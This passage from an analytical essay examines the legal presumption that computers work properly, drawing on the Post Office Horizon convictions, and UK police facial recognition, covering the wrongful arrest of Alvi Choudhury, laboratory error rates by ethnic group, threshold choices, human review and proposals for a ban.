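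Without the presumption that a computer was working properly, a shop might have to call a software engineer to prove the time on a till receipt. But the presumption disadvantages a defendant who needs evidence of a fault that only the computer's owner can see.

The Post Office cases show how much harm this can do. From 1999 Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when none was. The Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches for theft and false accounting, and courts convicted hundreds of them. Many could say only that they had taken nothing and that the computer must be wrong. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

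In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by legislation in 2024.

Lawyers disagree about how much to blame the wrongful Horizon convictions on the presumption that computers work correctly. The presumption is rebuttable, and better disclosure might have let defendants rebut it. The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems it had reason to know about. But the presumption gave the Post Office little incentive to look for faults, since it could rely on Horizon until someone else found evidence against the system.

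A rule requiring an expert would not have been enough either, because a reviewer has to be independent and candid as well as technically competent. A Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence in support of some prosecutions knew Horizon very well and had the technical competence that the branch managers lacked. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The engineer later told the public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness.

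The presumption that a computer was working properly has a further weakness when applied to AI tools. It gives a court almost no information about whether the tool's answer is right, because many of the errors described in earlier sections come from software that was working properly. A face search that returns the closest lookalike is doing what its developers designed it to do, and so is a language model that writes a plausible sentence.

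In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption that computers work properly. Bringing back section 69 for every record would again require proof that the computer was working properly, even for routine evidence such as till receipts. A narrower reform could keep the presumption for simple records that neither side disputes, and require the prosecution to produce fault logs and validation results once a defendant raises a specific and plausible doubt. A Post Office branch manager could have raised such a doubt by pointing to a shortfall that doubled on the screen while she tried to correct it.

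## Responsibility, unequal errors and the cost of doing without the tools

The Post Office blamed branch managers for errors in a system that it controlled and they did not. Responsibility for a face search is divided among more people. A company writes the software, a government department buys it, police chiefs choose its settings and several officers handle each result.

### Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the home in Southampton he shares with his parents. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. A search of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, had matched him with security footage of the burglar. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury offered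 evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly ten hours. He has a beard, and says the man in the footage had none and looked about 18.

Thames Valley Police, who were investigating the burglary, apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. They said it was based on officers' "own visual assessment" after the face search, but they had also told Choudhury that it "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements may be true, because officers can sincerely agree with a biased result. But an officer told Choudhury that the force did not need to draw wider lessons from his case, since face recognition was already under review.

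Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* recounts that Hampshire police arrested Choudhury, who then waited in a cell for Thames Valley officers to come and question him. He says those officers told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared his picture with the footage. If so, police made the comparison that should have prevented the arrest only at the end of his detention.

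Others can also place responsibility elsewhere. The developer, Cognitec, said later versions had greatly reduced the bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The Home Office, which procured the software, says in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on it that the algorithm makes no decisions, and that a trained operator and an investigator must review every match. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold in autumn 2024 to reduce the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council reversed the change within weeks because forces complained of getting fewer leads.

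### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues from accidents involving automated systems that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

An investigator who receives a face match often did not choose the threshold and may not know how many strangers' faces the software searched. Experiments with faces suggest that many people would accept a wrong match. If he accepts one and his force blames his judgement but keeps the same settings, the next investigator is likely to make the same mistake.

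Naming the person responsible gives that person a reason to check. An examiner who signs an opinion knows that a lawyer may question her about it a year later, so she has reason to record her doubts now. If the operator expects the investigator to catch errors and the investigator assumes the operator already has, two reviews can be weaker than one. The software also doesn't excuse everyone who handled Choudhury's case, since somebody could have checked his meetings before locking him up.

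Elish's argument is therefore stronger for some mistakes than for others. It is fair to blame an investigator for ignoring an alibi, but not for a threshold that his superiors chose and did not disclose. Whether he is to blame for trusting the match depends partly on what his force taught him. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match (HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share could be quite different.

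Senior officers are responsible for finding out whether the checks happen. Forces must audit 1% of their face searches, but seven of the 43 had not appointed an auditor, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Police chiefs knew about the bias in September 2024, but nobody told the data protection regulator, which could not press forces about it until it found out in late November 2025 (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

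### Error rates by ethnic group

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches for 401 volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. With no threshold for the match score, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared when the testers set a threshold and also searched for people who were not in the gallery.

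| Person searched for | False match at threshold 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | True match found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 86.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 90.5% |

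When the person sought was Black and not in the gallery, 5.5% of searches still returned somebody who scored above 0.8. This does not mean that the software misidentifies 5.5% of Black people, or that 5.5% of its matches are wrong. The person at risk is the stranger whose photograph came up, usually someone of the same ethnic group and sex as the person sought.

At a threshold of 0.8, false matches are about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, which is the ratio press reports often give. At 0.7 the ratio is only about 5, but the lower threshold is still far worse for Black women because it produces 716 false results per 1,000 searches instead of 99. The exact ratio at 0.8 is also very uncertain, because the rate for white women is so low that it may come from a single false match, although the gap is too large to be due to chance.

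The Home Office and police chiefs refused to say which threshold police use, but the Home Office said that at that threshold the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. False match rates in police use are probably higher than those in the table, because the police gallery is about 100 times larger.

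In the United States, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, also reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's September tests, which compared one photograph with another. In NIST's August search tests, Idemia's newest algorithm missed 1.11% of people in a gallery of 12 million, at a false positive rate of 0.1% (Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*). The company said it was in the top tier for demographic fairness, but neither a ranking nor an average gives the size of the gap between groups. For example, if the false positive rate were 0.55% for a tenth of the searches and 0.05% for the rest, the average would still be 0.1%.

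An Idemia algorithm is due to replace Cognitec's in Britain. The Home Office says tests found settings at which it was accurate and showed no significant variation between groups. But the old software also produced no false matches for any group at a setting of 0.9, although at that setting it missed more Black people than white people. Police will need to keep the new software at a fair setting even if a looser one produces more leads.

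### Who is in the gallery

A search can wrongly match someone only if their photograph is in the gallery. Suppose police arrest members of one group at three times the rate of another, so they are three times as likely to be in the gallery. If the software is also four times as likely to confuse two of their faces, and police search for both groups equally often, an innocent member of that group is about twelve times as likely to be wrongly matched.

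They don't, so the laboratory also calculated who would be the top false candidate if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrested them. The first column below comes from the arrest numbers it used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
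| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |

The software is only part of the reason. The test gallery held equal numbers of photographs from all six groups, so it had far more Asian and Black women than a gallery based on arrests would. In some comparisons, the choice of whom to search for had a larger effect than the software. When police searched equally for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates instead of 9%.

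Officers also choose whom to scan in the street, and better software would not change that choice. In South Wales, 24% of the 271 people officers picked for a face check with a phone in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of people arrested and about 7% of the population (Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026)).

Choudhury's photograph was in the gallery because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police took a second photograph of him in 2026, and he fears it will lead to more false matches. Inspectors also found photographs in the gallery that police should have deleted. Deleting them would protect the people in them from false matches, however accurate the software is.

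### What a reviewer can and cannot correct

The Home Office relies on human review to stop the bias from affecting investigations, but the laboratory did not test whether review does this. A reviewer who rejected 90% of false results for every group would reduce the harm but leave the ratio between groups unchanged. At a threshold of 0.7, the tool produces 510 false results per 1,000 searches for Black people who are not in the gallery, and 116 per 1,000 for white people who are not in it. After this review, about 51 and 12 would remain.

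People generally recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, so human review can also widen the gap. If the same reviewer rejected only 80% of the false matches for Black faces, 102 would remain, almost nine times as many as for white faces. These rejection rates are invented, but police forces could measure the real ones by testing their reviewers on faces from each group they police.

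Even an excellent examiner can't restore a true match that the software left out, or decide whose photographs police keep. Evidence that doesn't involve faces avoids the problem of recognition, but not everyone has it. An office worker with a calendar full of online meetings can show where he was more easily than a man who does odd jobs for cash.

The known errors have mostly involved people who are not white, but police also wrongly jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months after a face search, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

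### The cost of refusing or delaying

Delays in identifying a suspect can harm victims. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took about 14 days without a face search and typically minutes with one. The same force ran a face search on pictures from a bus and elsewhere to identify Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. Police arrested him within 48 hours of the attack, and he received a life sentence. Without the search he might have been free for another fortnight, though police might have recognised him sooner by other means.

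The inspectorate says searches also reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures, which spares some innocent people from public suspicion. The tools can also help the accused. In the California drug case, DNA software gave results that favoured the defendant, and the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a Florida defence lawyer had used Clearview AI to find a witness to a fatal car crash. The witness confirmed that the lawyer's client, Andrew Conlyn, had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the vehicular homicide charge.

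These cases show that the tools can help, but not how often. Inspectors found that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance, although police now run more than 300,000 a year. After the change to a stricter threshold in 2024, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match each month. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches, but the test pictures were much clearer than typical security footage. The lost results may therefore have included thousands of good leads a month, or they may have been mostly false matches. Police could find out by rerunning searches from solved cases at both settings.

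Delay does more harm when a laboratory already has a backlog. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 phones a month and can examine 90. After two years, 240 are waiting, and a new one takes nearly three months to reach an examiner. Victims wait longer for a charge, and innocent suspects wait longer for the message that clears them. If software raises capacity to 105, the queue shrinks by five a month and takes four years to clear. But if expert review then takes up a tenth of that capacity, the laboratory can examine only about 94 phones a month and the queue grows again, so review makes victims and suspects wait longer. Hiring more examiners or reviewing less of the routine output may solve this.

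### Calls for a ban

Some opponents of face recognition would accept the consequences of doing without it. The lawyer Gikay (2026) lists proposals to prohibit its use in public spaces or suspend it. The civil liberties group Liberty wants live scanning banned by default, with exceptions only for serious need and with independent authorisation. Big Brother Watch says there may be a place for searches of recorded images if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprints. However, it objects to the current settings and to searches of photographs that police hold unlawfully.

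One argument for a ban is that the safeguards have had years to work. Police rules already treat a match as only a lead, yet officers still arrest people without corroboration. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked after the threshold reversal whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias. A second argument holds even without errors, because more accurate live scanning would make it easier for a government to track everyone who attends a protest.

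The second argument is much stronger against scanning crowds than against searching for a burglar in one recorded image. The first applies to both, but it supports suspending searches until police can show that the safeguards work, rather than banning them permanently. A ban would also harm people whom a search would have protected, though nobody can identify them. Surveys reported by Policing Insight found that in 2026, 89% of the public supported using face recognition in criminal investigations. This support is a reason for lawmakers to hesitate before banning it, but most of those people face a lower risk of a false match than Choudhury does.

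### Who can afford an expert

Prosecutors can usually call on a police laboratory, and sometimes on the software's developer. A defendant without money has to persuade a court or a legal aid office to pay for an expert, often before anyone knows whether there is an error to find. In the Alabama murder case against Anthony Ray Hinton, for example, the state's examiners matched bullets to his mother's revolver. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that the court would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, and hired one he knew was inadequate. Hinton spent almost 30 years in prison before new tests failed to match the bullets to the gun and prosecutors dropped the charges.

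Requiring expert review only on the prosecution's side could worsen this imbalance, because the jury would hear that both the software and an examiner support the charge. The imbalance matters most for DNA mixtures, where even a good lawyer cannot tell whether a threshold was reasonable, and less when a time card can clear the suspect.

Public defenders could share specialists, so that an expert who has learned how one DNA program behaves could advise on dozens of cases. Defenders would also need access to the tools. Conlyn's lawyer had to ask Clearview for permission to run the search, whereas police can buy a subscription.
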